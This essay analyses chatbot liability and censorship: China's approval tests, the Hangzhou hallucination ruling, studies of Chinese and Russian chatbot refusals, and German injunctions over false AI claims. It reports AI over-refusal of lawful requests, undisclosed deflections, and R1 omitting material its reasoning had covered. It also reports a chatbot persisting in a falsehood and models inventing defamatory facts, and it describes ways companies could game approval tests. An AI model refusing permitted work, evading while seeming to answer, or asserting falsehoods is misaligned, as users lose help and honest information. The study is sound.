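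The rule on refusals is unusually direct for a content law. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and "all other questions shall be answered". The must-answer bank has to include at least 20 questions on each of these subjects: China's political system, beliefs, national image, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs. A nervous company would most like to refuse questions on these subjects. The drafters evidently expected overcaution and gave it regulatory consequences, which the invented provider's calculation did not include.

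But there are several ways around this. The refusal test scores the model, and the standard doesn't make clear whether questions blocked by a separate filter count as refusals. If they do, the hypothetical broad filter, which blocks 10% of lawful prompts, should block about 30 of the 300 must-answer questions and fail. If they don't, a company could pass with a model that refuses few questions and then put the broad filter in front of it.

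The standard also doesn't define a refusal, so a deflection, such as a paragraph of official phrases that doesn't address the question, might count as an answer. Under another clause, providers should make answers more helpful, but the assessment checks only whether they have technical measures for this. A company that assesses itself also writes its own questions, so it can choose must-answer questions that hardly any model would refuse.

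A company with a specialised model, one that serves a single field, may leave other subjects out of the must-answer bank, but it must then put them in the must-refuse bank. The maker of a medical chatbot could leave out Chinese history, for example. The test would then count a refusal to say when a dynasty fell as correct and an answer as a failure, although the question is lawful and safe. The rule requires over-refusal by design, and it gives small companies a reason to call their products specialised, since it is easier to train a model to refuse questions about history than to discuss them acceptably.

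The legal weight of these provisions varies. The main text sets the 90% mark and the duty to answer ordinary questions as requirements. An appendix labelled "for Reference" gives the size of the keyword list and question banks, the samples, and the 95% and 5% marks, but it still classes a model that misses the marks as non-compliant. The Georgetown University centre that translated the standard considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release new models.

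Nothing in the Measures makes passing the approval test a defence for banned answers that a service gives later. Suppose a newly approved service receives a million risky prompts in its first year, its raw model answers 10% of them badly, and its filter catches 99% of the bad answers. About 1,000 banned answers would reach users. Those results would satisfy the approval test, but the provider must act on and report every banned answer it discovers. A company that worries about those 1,000 answers will keep tightening its filter after approval, when the must-answer test no longer restrains it as much, although it must repeat its safety assessment after important updates to the model.

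### The invented campus

The courts have treated ordinary factual errors differently. On 29 June 2025, a man asked a chatbot about admissions to a college in Yunnan province, and it gave him false information about a campus that Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes as nonexistent. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan, about $14,400, if it was wrong. After he pasted in the college's own admissions information, the chatbot admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

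The court dismissed the claim. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons, in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), dates the decision to December 2025 and cites the court's notice of 29 December, which announced that the judgment had already taken effect. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG puts the decision in January 2026, which must be too late given that notice.

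The court held that the promise of compensation did not bind the company, because an AI system is not a legal person and can't make promises, and the company had not used the chatbot to make one on its behalf. The court also held that the user could not reasonably rely on a promise that the software had generated at random.

More importantly, the judges applied fault liability to the error instead of strict product liability. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a court report in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报, gives four reasons. A general chatbot has no specific use against which to inspect its quality. The information it produces is not usually highly dangerous. The provider can't sufficiently foresee or control each answer. And strict liability might hold back the industry. In a comment published with the report, Xiao Wan, a judge at the court, added that no output can be fully reproduced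 and that heavy liability could have a chilling effect on innovation, whereas the concern in *Smith v. California* was a chilling effect on lawful speech.

To decide whether the company was at fault, the court set out three duties. A provider must strictly review content for illegal material, clearly warn users that answers may be wrong, and use the industry's usual techniques to make answers more reliable. The company had displayed warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and beside the conversation. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up relevant documents before the model writes its answer. According to King & Wood Mallesons, the court also counted the model's completed security filing in the company's favour. A completed filing therefore has some value as evidence of care in a civil case, even though the Measures don't make it a defence.

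The user also failed to prove that he had lost anything or that the error had affected his choice of college. Strict liability still requires harm, so the company might have won even under that rule, which makes the case a limited test of the fault rule. The court indicated that it would expect more from services in medicine, psychological counselling or emotional companionship.

The Supreme People's Court has since taken the same approach as this local ruling, which would not have settled the matter nationwide on its own. In March 2026, the court's president told the national legislature that the courts had allowed a "margin for error" in new technology, as Dang reported in the *South China Morning Post*. In September, the court issued guidance on AI disputes. According to Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, the guidance makes fault liability the default for harm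 caused by AI unless existing law provides otherwise. It is a policy document that creates no new law, but it carries considerable authority with lower courts.

Fault liability does not protect companies that set out to deceive. In 2026, a higher court in Hangzhou ordered two AI providers to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan for mass-producing fake product endorsements (Jiang, 2026, *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme*). Courts have also held AI platforms liable in copyright cases over images of the character Ultraman.

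### Two standards for one chatbot

How strict the duty is for illegal content remains unclear. According to the Zhejiang newspaper, the court called it a duty of strict review, which a company might satisfy if it reviewed its output rigorously but still missed something. In a comment in the same newspaper, Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, interprets the ruling more strictly. He describes a duty of result, under which the provider is at fault as soon as the model generates illegal content. Cheng still calls this fault, but it amounts to strict liability. The full judgment was still unpublished in February 2026, so outsiders could not check which reading fits better.

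On either reading, a provider does best to sort questions by subject. It faces almost no legal consequences for a wrong answer about a college campus if it shows a warning and uses the usual techniques, so even a 10% chance of error gives it no legal reason to refuse. On a political question, a far smaller chance of a banned answer may be reason enough to refuse, because a warning doesn't protect the provider and the authorities can suspend the service.

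The combination is bad for honesty. The chatbot in the Hangzhou case kept asserting a falsehood after the user had corrected it, and the court still found that the company had taken enough care. According to King & Wood Mallesons, a general chatbot only has to be as reliable as the market average. If every company does what the others do, none has a legal reason to train its model to say when it doesn't know, though customers may well demand more accuracy than the courts do. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University quoted in 浙江法治报 (2026), considers it unrealistic to hold developers responsible for the accuracy of everything their models generate, but warns them not to use this as an excuse.

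Some errors fall under both standards. Article 4 bans "fake and harmful information", so an invented death toll for a flood could be an ordinary mistake or illegal content, depending on how officials see it. False statements about people are also harder to classify. Under the Supreme People's Court's guidance, a provider may be liable if it doesn't act promptly after receiving proper notice that its service is infringing someone's personality rights, which include reputation. Wu's objection to liability after complaints applies here too, because the easy response for a chatbot company is to stop its model from discussing anyone who complains.

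When the approval test requires a chatbot to answer questions on a sensitive subject, the company's safest choice is a short reply that its lawyers have already checked. This would probably count as an answer in the must-answer test, and a filter could send it every time a keyword appeared. The reply might not address the user's question, and the user might not realise that the chatbot had withheld anything.

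## What Chinese and Russian chatbots refuse, avoid and get wrong

Chinese chatbots often withhold help without saying so, and do this far more in Chinese than in English. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in an experiment that varied political requests one feature at a time, which makes it the best evidence so far on what these systems refuse.

### The same request in three places

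The researchers tested ten models: four from Chinese companies (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four from American companies (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), and two small models that anyone can download. In 216 requests, an ordinary citizen asked for help with peaceful, lawful political activity. Each request had three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The same campaign might take place in Guangzhou, Lyon or an invented town called Riverton.

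| Share of English requests openly refused | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Refusals were 62 percentage points more common for requests about China than for otherwise identical requests about foreign countries, a gap that a general reluctance to discuss politics can't explain. Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for a Chinese city it declined and pointed the user to official channels. Two AI reviewers labelled the answers. People who labelled a sample of 480 found a similar gap, with refusal rates of 77.3% for China and 21.6% for foreign countries.

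The Chinese average for foreign places comes mostly from Doubao, which refused 61.1% of these requests. The other three models refused between 11% and 13%.

Half of the requests asked for help organising other people, for instance in a strike or a petition, and the Chinese models refused 59.7% of these. The other half asked for help expressing the user's own opinion, for instance in a newspaper article, and the models refused 32.6% of those. Even when requests supported the government, they refused 53.7% of those to organise and 23.6% of those to write. Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The models again differed widely. Doubao's refusal rate was 49 points higher for organising than for expressing an opinion, while DeepSeek's was almost the same for both.

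The Chinese models also refused 42% of requests that involved criticising a government but not organising anyone. The study's regression implies a refusal rate of about 4% for comparable requests with no political content, such as a request for a guide to a library book drive. The 42% is an average over all three places, so the rate for criticism of the Chinese government was presumably higher.

The researchers tested whether this happens because the models can't distinguish criticism from mobilisation. They gave the Chinese models the same requests in Chinese and asked only for a label. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi labelled the requests that organised nobody as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time. In 61 of 72 attempts, Doubao refused even to label requests about organising in China. DeepSeek refused 35% of the requests it had labelled non-mobilising, Qwen 18% and Kimi 8%. These last three figures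 are provisional because they pair labels given in Chinese with refusals given in English.

The hypothetical provider discussed earlier refused a whole class of prompts because it had no easy way to pick out the safe ones. Here, asking the model one extra question would have separated most of the criticism from the mobilisation. But the distinction may be of little legal use to a Chinese company, because Article 4 of the Interim Measures bans content that harms the nation's image, and a critical newspaper article could do that without mobilising anyone.

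When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the refusal gap between China and foreign countries shrank from 62 points to 18, but deflections rose from 2% of political answers to 23%. The researchers counted answers that only referred the user to official channels as refusals, so most of these deflections probably gave some of the requested help, heavily qualified. If deflections also count as failures to help, the Chinese-language gap widens to 32 points. Counting only open refusals therefore underestimates how much help the chatbots withhold in Chinese.

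A separate comparison found no clear difference between the two countries' models. It used 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as rigging elections, and 58 harmful non-political requests of similar severity. Chinese models refused 88.8% of the political requests and 100% of the non-political ones, while American models refused 64.7% and 94.3%. The gap between the countries was about 18 points larger for political requests, but this wasn't statistically significant, because 17 of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four produce a difference at least that large (p = 0.243). Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference disappears. With so few models, the test could detect only a very consistent effect, so the result doesn't show that the two groups behave alike.

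### Questions of fact

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, such as who the journalist Gao Yu is and what happened at Tiananmen in 1989. They asked each model all the questions in each of 100 separate conversations, though they obtained fewer conversations from Ernie Bot. Seven of the models date from 2023 and two from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The table gives Pan and Xu's results for questions in Chinese, at the lowest temperature they used for each model.

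| Model | Questions refused | Average length in characters | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 60.2% | 172 | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 36.5% | 265 | 22.6% |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 31.7% | 180 | 17.7% |
| ChatGLM (China) | 9.9% | 422 | 8.6% |
| Llama2-uncensored (US) | 2.8% | 319 | not measured |
| GPT-4 (US) | 2.4% | 377 | 10.0% |
| Llama2 (US) | 1.3% | 315 | not measured |
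| GPT-4o (US) | 0.0% | 965 | 8.0% |
| GPT-3.5 (US) | 0.0% | 513 | 6.2% |

The refusals seem to depend little on random sampling. DeepSeek refused 36.5% of the questions at sampling temperatures of both zero and 0.7, and Ernie Bot's rate barely changed. The subject mattered much more. The Chinese models refused most often on democratic movements and ethnic conflict, and rarely on Chinese leaders and their policies. On 30 less sensitive questions, including ones about Xi Jinping and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller.

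An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it missed the essential facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. Some answers disputed the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China described him that way. Others left out the main point, such as an answer about internet censorship that said the government managed the internet lawfully but never mentioned blocking. Some were invented, such as one model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

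BaiChuan's low figure in the last column is misleading. It refused 60% of the questions, the most of the nine models, so refusals evidently don't count as inaccurate. If the percentages are shares of all responses, about 21% of the answers BaiChuan gave were completely wrong, compared with 36% for DeepSeek and 6% for GPT-3.5.

These figures are rough. The automated accuracy labels agreed with human judgements only 83% of the time. Some errors will be ordinary hallucinations about obscure people. Refusals were counted by looking for stock phrases in short replies, so the count would have missed a long, polite evasion.

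### Where the restrictions are built in

A Chinese company can train a model to refuse, but training doesn't guarantee that it will. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, studied the additional blocks in DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen, Doubao and Baidu Chat. They think training alone isn't necessarily reliable enough for strict information controls. Chinese internet companies also had years of practice with filters on services such as WeChat.

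The services can check a user's question, the web pages the chatbot finds and the finished answer. Ablove and colleagues found that DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked exactly the same questions on all five attempts, as a deterministic filter would. Blocks on answers were much less consistent. Of the 349 questions whose answers a service blocked at least once, only 29 led to a block on all five attempts, because the model writes a different answer each time and only some versions trigger the filter. Baidu Chat rarely blocked questions, and 78.6% of its blocks came at the answer stage.

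Chatbots usually display text while the model is still generating it, so a filter that checks answers late may block one after the user has already read half of it. DeepSeek's app interrupts or overwrites such answers, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). Pan and Xu found that Ernie Bot responded to some prompts by suggesting a change of subject, then erased the whole earlier conversation from the user's history.

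Ablove and colleagues report that all five services sent part or all of a blocked answer to the user's device before hiding it, and that the text from DeepSeek and Qwen was on average nearly as long as a normal answer. A company that feared every violation would hold each answer back until the filter had approved it, so these companies evidently accepted some risk in exchange for a faster service. Perhaps they worry more about text that a user can screenshot than about text that vanishes after a second. In February 2025, Ablove and colleagues found the same blocks outside mainland China, from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan.

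These filters don't affect a copy of the model that someone downloads and runs privately. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) used downloadable models to find out how they behaved without the filters. They collected 10,030 English questions, mostly from Reddit and Twitter, that DeepSeek's R1 model wouldn't answer properly and that three American models didn't treat as unsafe. Because they kept only questions that R1 failed, the collection doesn't measure how often it refuses. They then wrote 2,880 new questions, 30 on each of 96 sensitive subjects, and R1 failed all 30 on 66 of the subjects.

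R1 openly refused in only 2.7% of the 10,030 cases. In the other 97.3% it gave a stock answer favourable to China. Asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times, and it looked forward to reunification. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in these cases it left the reasoning blank.

The same model summarised and translated censored articles without any sign of restriction. Its training therefore seems to have targeted direct questions, even though the law bans the content in any form. The official approval tests consist largely of questions, so a company that trained its model mainly to pass them might produce one that behaves this way. Naseh and colleagues had no access to DeepSeek's training records, so this remains a guess.

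Under the same law, DeepSeek trained caution into the weights and added filters, while Alibaba relied mostly on its hosted service to restrict answers. Alibaba's QwQ-32B model, run privately, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions. That count may leave out stock answers, but the contrast with R1 is large. The same model was much stricter on Alibaba's website, though the study gives no refusal rate there. The approval standard now makes Alibaba's approach harder, because it tests a model's raw output.

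Training a refusal into a model's weights takes few examples, but the refusal can spread further than the developer intended, at least in a small model. In another experiment, Naseh and colleagues added 30 stock answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples for a small Qwen model. Afterwards it gave restricted answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and the restriction spread to sensitive subjects not covered by the 30 examples. The model still answered science questions, but it skipped its reasoning more often. Training on ten copies of one fixed refusal produced restricted answers to 98.5% of the Taiwan questions, compared with 82% for ten varied stock answers.

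### Russian chatbots

There is less evidence on Russian systems, and it is older. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) analysed replies from 14 models to the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the name of a political figure. The prompts covered 2,371 people in the six official languages of the United Nations. Only 3.3% of the 156,486 replies were refusals, but two Russian models had very high refusal rates in Russian: GigaChat, from the bank Sberbank, and YandexGPT, from the search company Yandex. Both refused most often about people born in Russia. YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish, which a focus on Russian politics wouldn't explain.

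Noels and colleagues sorted refusals by how the system probably produced them. An error message in place of an answer suggests a filter, as does identical text in reply to many different questions, because a model that samples its words would vary them. Refusals with varied wording probably come from the model itself. GigaChat and YandexGPT produced many of the identical texts, so they probably have filters that replace the model's answer with a fixed reply. When asked a question in Russian about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT replied that many websites had information on the subject and linked to Yandex's search page. The researchers counted this as a refusal, though YandexGPT never openly declined to answer.

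The Russian pattern is more likely to come from deliberate moderation than from missing information. Some models refuse because they lack information about the person named, but a model built in Russia should have the most on Russian politicians, especially in Russian. The study doesn't connect the refusals to any Russian statute, so it doesn't show whether the law requires this moderation. Google's Gemini, with its standard safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries, and the United States has no comparable ban on discussing politicians. A company may therefore be cautious about politics at home for commercial reasons alone.

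### Refusals, deflections and false answers

A user who gets an open refusal has no answer but knows to look elsewhere, even if the refusal is as clumsy as DeepSeek's error message "Content Exists Risk". In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 subjects that the Chinese authorities had censored. DeepSeek's servers returned that error message for four subjects and an empty reply for eight.

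A further 72 answers were less candid. R1's written reasoning mentioned the subject, but the answer that followed contained none of the words that named it. This is stronger evidence of suppression than a short or mistaken answer, because R1 had produced relevant material and then left it out. The comparison with uncensored subjects is weak, however, because the sample had only 20. R1 left out none of them in this way, but if the true rate were the same 11%, a sample of that size would still show no cases about one time in eleven.

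Omissions are also hard to detect. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model left out an accusation or achievement that at least 80% of the models mentioned. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but left out a lot about them. This finding rests on few people, because the models agreed on accusations and achievements concerning international crimes for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China. It is also limited because most of the models were Western and Wenxiaoyan's answers were generally short.

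False answers do the most harm to people who know too little to recognise them. A school pupil who reads that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist may repeat it in an essay. Pan and Xu make a similar point about refusals. People who already know the politics often ask only to test the system, but others want to learn, and some may not realise that their question is political. DeepSeek, for example, refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and the researchers suspect the cause was a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong.

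A deflection isn't always worse than a refusal. Someone in China who wants to organise a petition may find it useful to hear which official channels exist, and may even be safer using them. The reply becomes dishonest when it presents those channels as the whole answer. Adding that the chatbot can't help with the petition itself would mostly fix this.

The Chinese approval tests give a company little reason to add that sentence, since a vague reply may pass as an answer. The false answers are probably not deliberate. Noels and colleagues doubt that a provider would deliberately make a model invent facts, and training a model to avoid a subject may be enough to make its answers about it unreliable.

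### Law, training data or general caution

The Chinese models may show this pattern because they learned from censored text. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, tested this idea on Western models, which don't have to pass a Chinese approval test. They asked the same questions in Simplified characters, used in mainland China, and in Traditional characters, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. They found some sign of bias in all seven models, and the answers in Simplified characters were more neutral and closer to censored writing. Censored or state-produced training text can therefore affect a model without any order from a regulator.

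It probably doesn't account for most of the refusals. The American models in Pan and Xu's test refused at most 2.8% of the questions in Chinese, while the Chinese models refused 10% to 60%. Pan and Xu found that switching a model from Chinese to English reduced its refusals by much less than the difference between Chinese and American models. DeepSeek-V3, a general model that contributed to R1's training, gave stock answers or refusals to only 13% of the 10,030 questions that R1 failed, according to Naseh and colleagues. Some drop was inevitable because the researchers had chosen questions that R1 failed, but a fall to 13% suggests that much of R1's restriction came from a later stage of training, which DeepSeek controlled.

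The evidence on language is not entirely consistent. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, found that DeepSeek's chat model passed five of ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese but only one in English. A model trained on censored Chinese text would be expected to do worse in Chinese. The test was small, and it used Traditional characters, so the model may have drawn on Taiwanese writing. Ko is a Taiwanese legislator, and an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty to pass.

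General caution explains part of the pattern. The American models in Liu and colleagues' experiment refused 22.9% of requests about China and almost none about other places, though no Chinese regulator oversees them. If the same caution affects the Chinese models equally, it accounts for about 23 of their 62 percentage points, and something specific to Chinese companies accounts for the other 39 or so.

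Chinese law is the most plausible source of the rest. It lists the subjects to avoid, regulators test for them, and companies have tightened their filters during official campaigns. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested, released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, refused far less than the Chinese models released afterwards. This suggests that regulation mattered, but ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain its openness, and one model is too little evidence to decide. Pan and Xu state that their design doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals, and Liu and colleagues say the same of theirs.

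Even if the law is the cause, these experiments don't show whether its strictness matters. If a government bans help with protests, chatbots will refuse to give it whether liability is strict or based on fault. To separate the effect of strictness from the effect of the ban, researchers would need to follow the same service before and after a change in the penalty or in the care the law requires, which no study described here does.

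Refusals of requests that fall outside the ban are the best sign of overcaution. Requests about foreign places, such as a petition in Lyon, pose little threat to China's social stability, but DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi refused about one in nine of them, and Doubao refused more than half. The American models refused none. Companies may refuse such requests to be safe, but the Taiwan experiment suggests that a model trained to refuse one subject may also start refusing related ones. If so, the law is the reason companies train models to refuse, but the training method is the reason the refusals extend beyond the ban.

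## False statements about people: Germany and the United States

Chinese law lists subjects that a chatbot company should avoid, while German courts deal with individual statements. Someone who is falsely accused can ask a judge to forbid the accusation, and whoever made it then risks a fine for each repetition. In May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) issued such an order against Google in a case brought by two publishers (26 O 869/26). The accusations were in AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes above Google's ordinary search results.

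### The Munich injunction

On 20 January 2026, a Google search for the online shop Verlagshaus24 together with the German word for "scam" produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. Google's autocomplete suggests the word "scam" after the shop's name. According to the overview, the shop and a related publisher, GeraMond, lured customers into subscription traps, demanded money they had already paid, and often changed names to avoid identification. Six days later, the same search produced a different text with the new accusation that the shop sent bills based on phone calls that had never taken place.

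None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious companies that the overviews mentioned. The first source was a law firm's warning about another business, so the model had probably merged facts about different companies. The publishers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still gave much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked them for more information.

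Google argued in court that it was only running a search engine. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled in 2018 that a search engine must act only when someone gives it specific notice of an obvious violation, because it can't check the whole internet in advance and people need search engines to use the internet. The Munich judges decided that this protection didn't cover the overviews, because Google's system had written them in its own words, arranged them under its own headings and added claims that no source contained. They reasoned that only Google could influence the algorithms, that it could at least have compared each overview with the pages it was based on, and that people can search the internet without AI summaries.

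The court therefore treated the overviews as Google's own statements and denied Google the exemption that EU law gives to hosts of other people's content. Volokh uses the same reasoning to argue that Section 230 should not protect chatbots.

Google also argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges answered that people remain liable for a false statement even if a reader could disprove it with some research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. The overviews made sense on their own and gave no hint that they might be wrong. The judges added that if users had to check every link, the feature would be much less useful than Google claimed.

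The rules of proof also helped the publishers. In Germany, whoever spreads a factual claim that damages a reputation generally has to prove it. Google submitted complaints from review sites, but the court held that reviews by unknown customers didn't establish the facts. A provider that can't prove a true statement therefore has a reason to withhold it, which is the danger the U.S. Supreme Court saw in *Sullivan*.

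The judges classed some of the accusations, such as the one about dubious practices, as opinions, which German law normally protects even when they are harsh. They gave these little protection because the opinions rested on false facts and came from an algorithm rather than a person with a conviction to express. But they declined to ban the claim that the publishers worked with a debt collection agency, which is not very damaging and which the publishers hadn't disproved. They also rejected a request to ban an accusation that neither overview had contained.

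Google told the news site The Decoder that the "overwhelming majority" of its overviews are accurate, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). That claim, which may well be true, describes an average, whereas the publishers had sued over particular errors. On 12 June, Nieuws.nl's *Google gaat in beroep tegen Duitse AI-aansprakelijkheid* (2026) reported that Google would appeal. The injunction remains in force in the meantime, according to *Germany*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation. An appeal goes to the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The Federal Court of Justice doesn't hear appeals over preliminary injunctions, so it could settle the question only if the parties also went to a full trial.

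The ruling doesn't bind other German courts. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The theory has some support, since another chamber of the same court had already held OpenAI responsible for song lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, discusses the Munich judgment alongside one a Berlin court gave a few days later and describes the debate as still emerging.

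### Grok and Campact

A court in Hamburg had also held an AI company responsible for what its chatbot wrote, eight months before the Munich ruling. On 6 August 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replied to a user of the social network X with a list of German organisations that it described as heavily dependent on public funding. Grok wrote that one of them, the campaign group Campact, got a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

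In its order of 23 September 2025 (324 O 461/25), LG Hamburg (2025) banned the claim without a hearing. The published copy omits the company's name, but *Campact v. XAI*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, identifies it as xAI. The court held that xAI had adopted Grok's statements by presenting them on its account, and that it didn't matter that an AI system had written them. It also rejected the idea that readers discount what a chatbot writes. Because Grok describes its answers as based on facts, the judges expected readers to trust them more.

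The case is a weak test of the law because xAI offered no evidence about Campact's funding, so the court treated the claim as untrue. Grok's reply was also a public post that stayed online, and xAI could comply with part of the order by deleting it. The rest of the order is harder to comply with because, as heise online's *LG Hamburg* explains, xAI must also ensure that Grok doesn't make the claim again. The list included several other organisations, but the order protects only Campact. Any other group that considered its entry false would have to bring its own case.

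### How German injunctions work

A dispute of this kind usually starts with a lawyer's letter demanding a signed promise not to repeat the statement and to pay a penalty for any breach. If the other side refuses, the injured person can ask a court for an injunction, which does not require fault. According to the official German text of the Munich judgment, LG München I (2026), anyone who causes the interference is responsible for stopping it, whether or not they were careless. But German law generally awards damages only for intent or negligence.

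If the company repeats the statement after the injunction, the injured person can ask the court to impose a fine, which goes to the state. In both the Google and the xAI orders, the maximum is 250,000 euros for each breach. The court can also order detention for up to six months, with a limit of two years in total. In Google's case, members of its management would serve the detention.

A company can be fined for breaking a German injunction only if it did so intentionally or negligently, because German constitutional law treats the fine partly as a punishment. German injunctions are therefore not quite zero-tolerance rules, although the order itself is strict. Courts still expect a great deal of care from anyone already under an order. A provider that knew its model chose words at random and added no filter could hardly argue that a repetition was unforeseeable.

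The order also covers more than the exact words, because German courts apply what lawyers call the core doctrine and extend an injunction to statements with the same essential content. A ban on writing that a publisher lures customers into subscription traps would also cover the sentence "This publisher tricks people into subscriptions they never wanted," but not a new accusation of tax evasion. The Munich order refers to copies of the two overviews, which helps define what it bans, but the judges declined to limit it to particular search terms.

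By the time of the hearing, Google's system had stopped producing the disputed text and instead produced overviews explaining that readers should not confuse the publisher with a similar, dubious company. Munich Regional Court I still found a risk of repetition. Google hadn't signed a promise backed by a penalty, and by its own account, nobody could reliably rule out that its algorithms would show the old claims again. The randomness of Google's system thus became a reason for the injunction, whereas a newspaper that has corrected its website can be fairly sure that the old sentence won't reappear by chance.

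### Why a model cannot simply obey

An order never to repeat a statement is meant for a speaker who can recognise the statement and decide not to make it. A language model has no list of forbidden claims to check before it picks the next word. The provider can put the order into the model's instructions or train the model to avoid the claim, but either step only changes how likely the model is to make it. Training can also affect other subjects. In the experiment by Naseh and colleagues, training a small model on 30 stock answers about Taiwan made it evasive on other sensitive subjects. A model trained to say nothing bad about one publisher might become less willing to discuss complaints about others.

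A deterministic filter for the exact sentence is reliable but almost useless, because it misses paraphrases. If five words in the sentence each have six possible substitutes, it has 16,807 versions before any change in word order or language. The name of the person or company is much easier to catch, because an accusation has to identify its target somehow. A filter that blocks every answer containing the name will therefore stop nearly every paraphrase, but it will also block everything true and useful about that person or company.

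The provider could instead use a classifier that reads each answer containing the name and blocks only those that make the forbidden accusation. Suppose users receive 1,000 answers a day about a publisher, 1 in 10,000 repeats the banned claim, and the classifier misses 1% of these. The classifier would reduce the expected number of violations from 36.5 a year to 0.365, leaving a 69% chance of a year without any. Blocking the name would reduce violations to almost zero, but if each answer is worth one cent, it would cost the provider 3,650 euros a year in lost business.

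If the court imposed 250,000 euros for every violation, a provider using the classifier could expect to pay about 91,000 euros a year in fines, so blocking the name would be far cheaper. The two options would cost the same at an average fine of 10,000 euros per violation. But if the court accepted the classifier as reasonable care, the provider would owe nothing for the errors the classifier missed and could keep answering questions about the publisher. The fault requirement could therefore matter a lot, provided courts say in advance what kind of filter is good enough.

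Suppose that, for people who have never obtained an order, one false accusation in 10,000 leads to a legal dispute costing 10,000 euros. The average cost per false accusation is then one euro, so a provider that earns one cent per answer will answer whenever the risk of a false accusation is below 1 in 100. For someone protected by an order, with a fine of 250,000 euros per violation, the threshold is 4 in 100 million. German injunctions therefore give a provider much more reason to stop discussing people who have sued than to stop discussing people in general.

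There is also a mathematical reason to expect some false statements. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). A model is calibrated if its probabilities match reality, so that about 30% of the statements to which it gives a 30% chance are true. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as where someone ate lunch, which nobody can work out from other facts. It states roughly that

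rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections

The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact never appeared there. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. If 20% of the facts appear once, about 20% of new facts will be unfamiliar, and a calibrated model has to leave about 20% of its probability for them. But it can't distinguish the true ones from the many more false statements that look equally plausible, so most of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

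People who are rarely mentioned are therefore a particular problem. A national leader's career appears in thousands of documents, while a local mayor's role in a court case may appear in one. The theorem doesn't estimate how often a model will defame someone, because most false facts about people are harmless. It applies to a model that has learned to imitate text and has to produce a statement. A follow-up paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Vempala and Edwin Zhang, stresses that a model can avoid these errors by abstaining, for instance by answering "I don't know". It argues that common tests discourage this, because a wrong guess usually scores no worse than abstaining.

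The follow-up paper proposes telling the model how confident it must be to answer and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If a correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, then answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. If t is 90%, the penalty is nine points. Legal penalties have a similar effect on the provider, but a penalty of 250,000 euros requires more certainty than any provider can measure, so a model that abstained when in doubt would refuse every question about the person.

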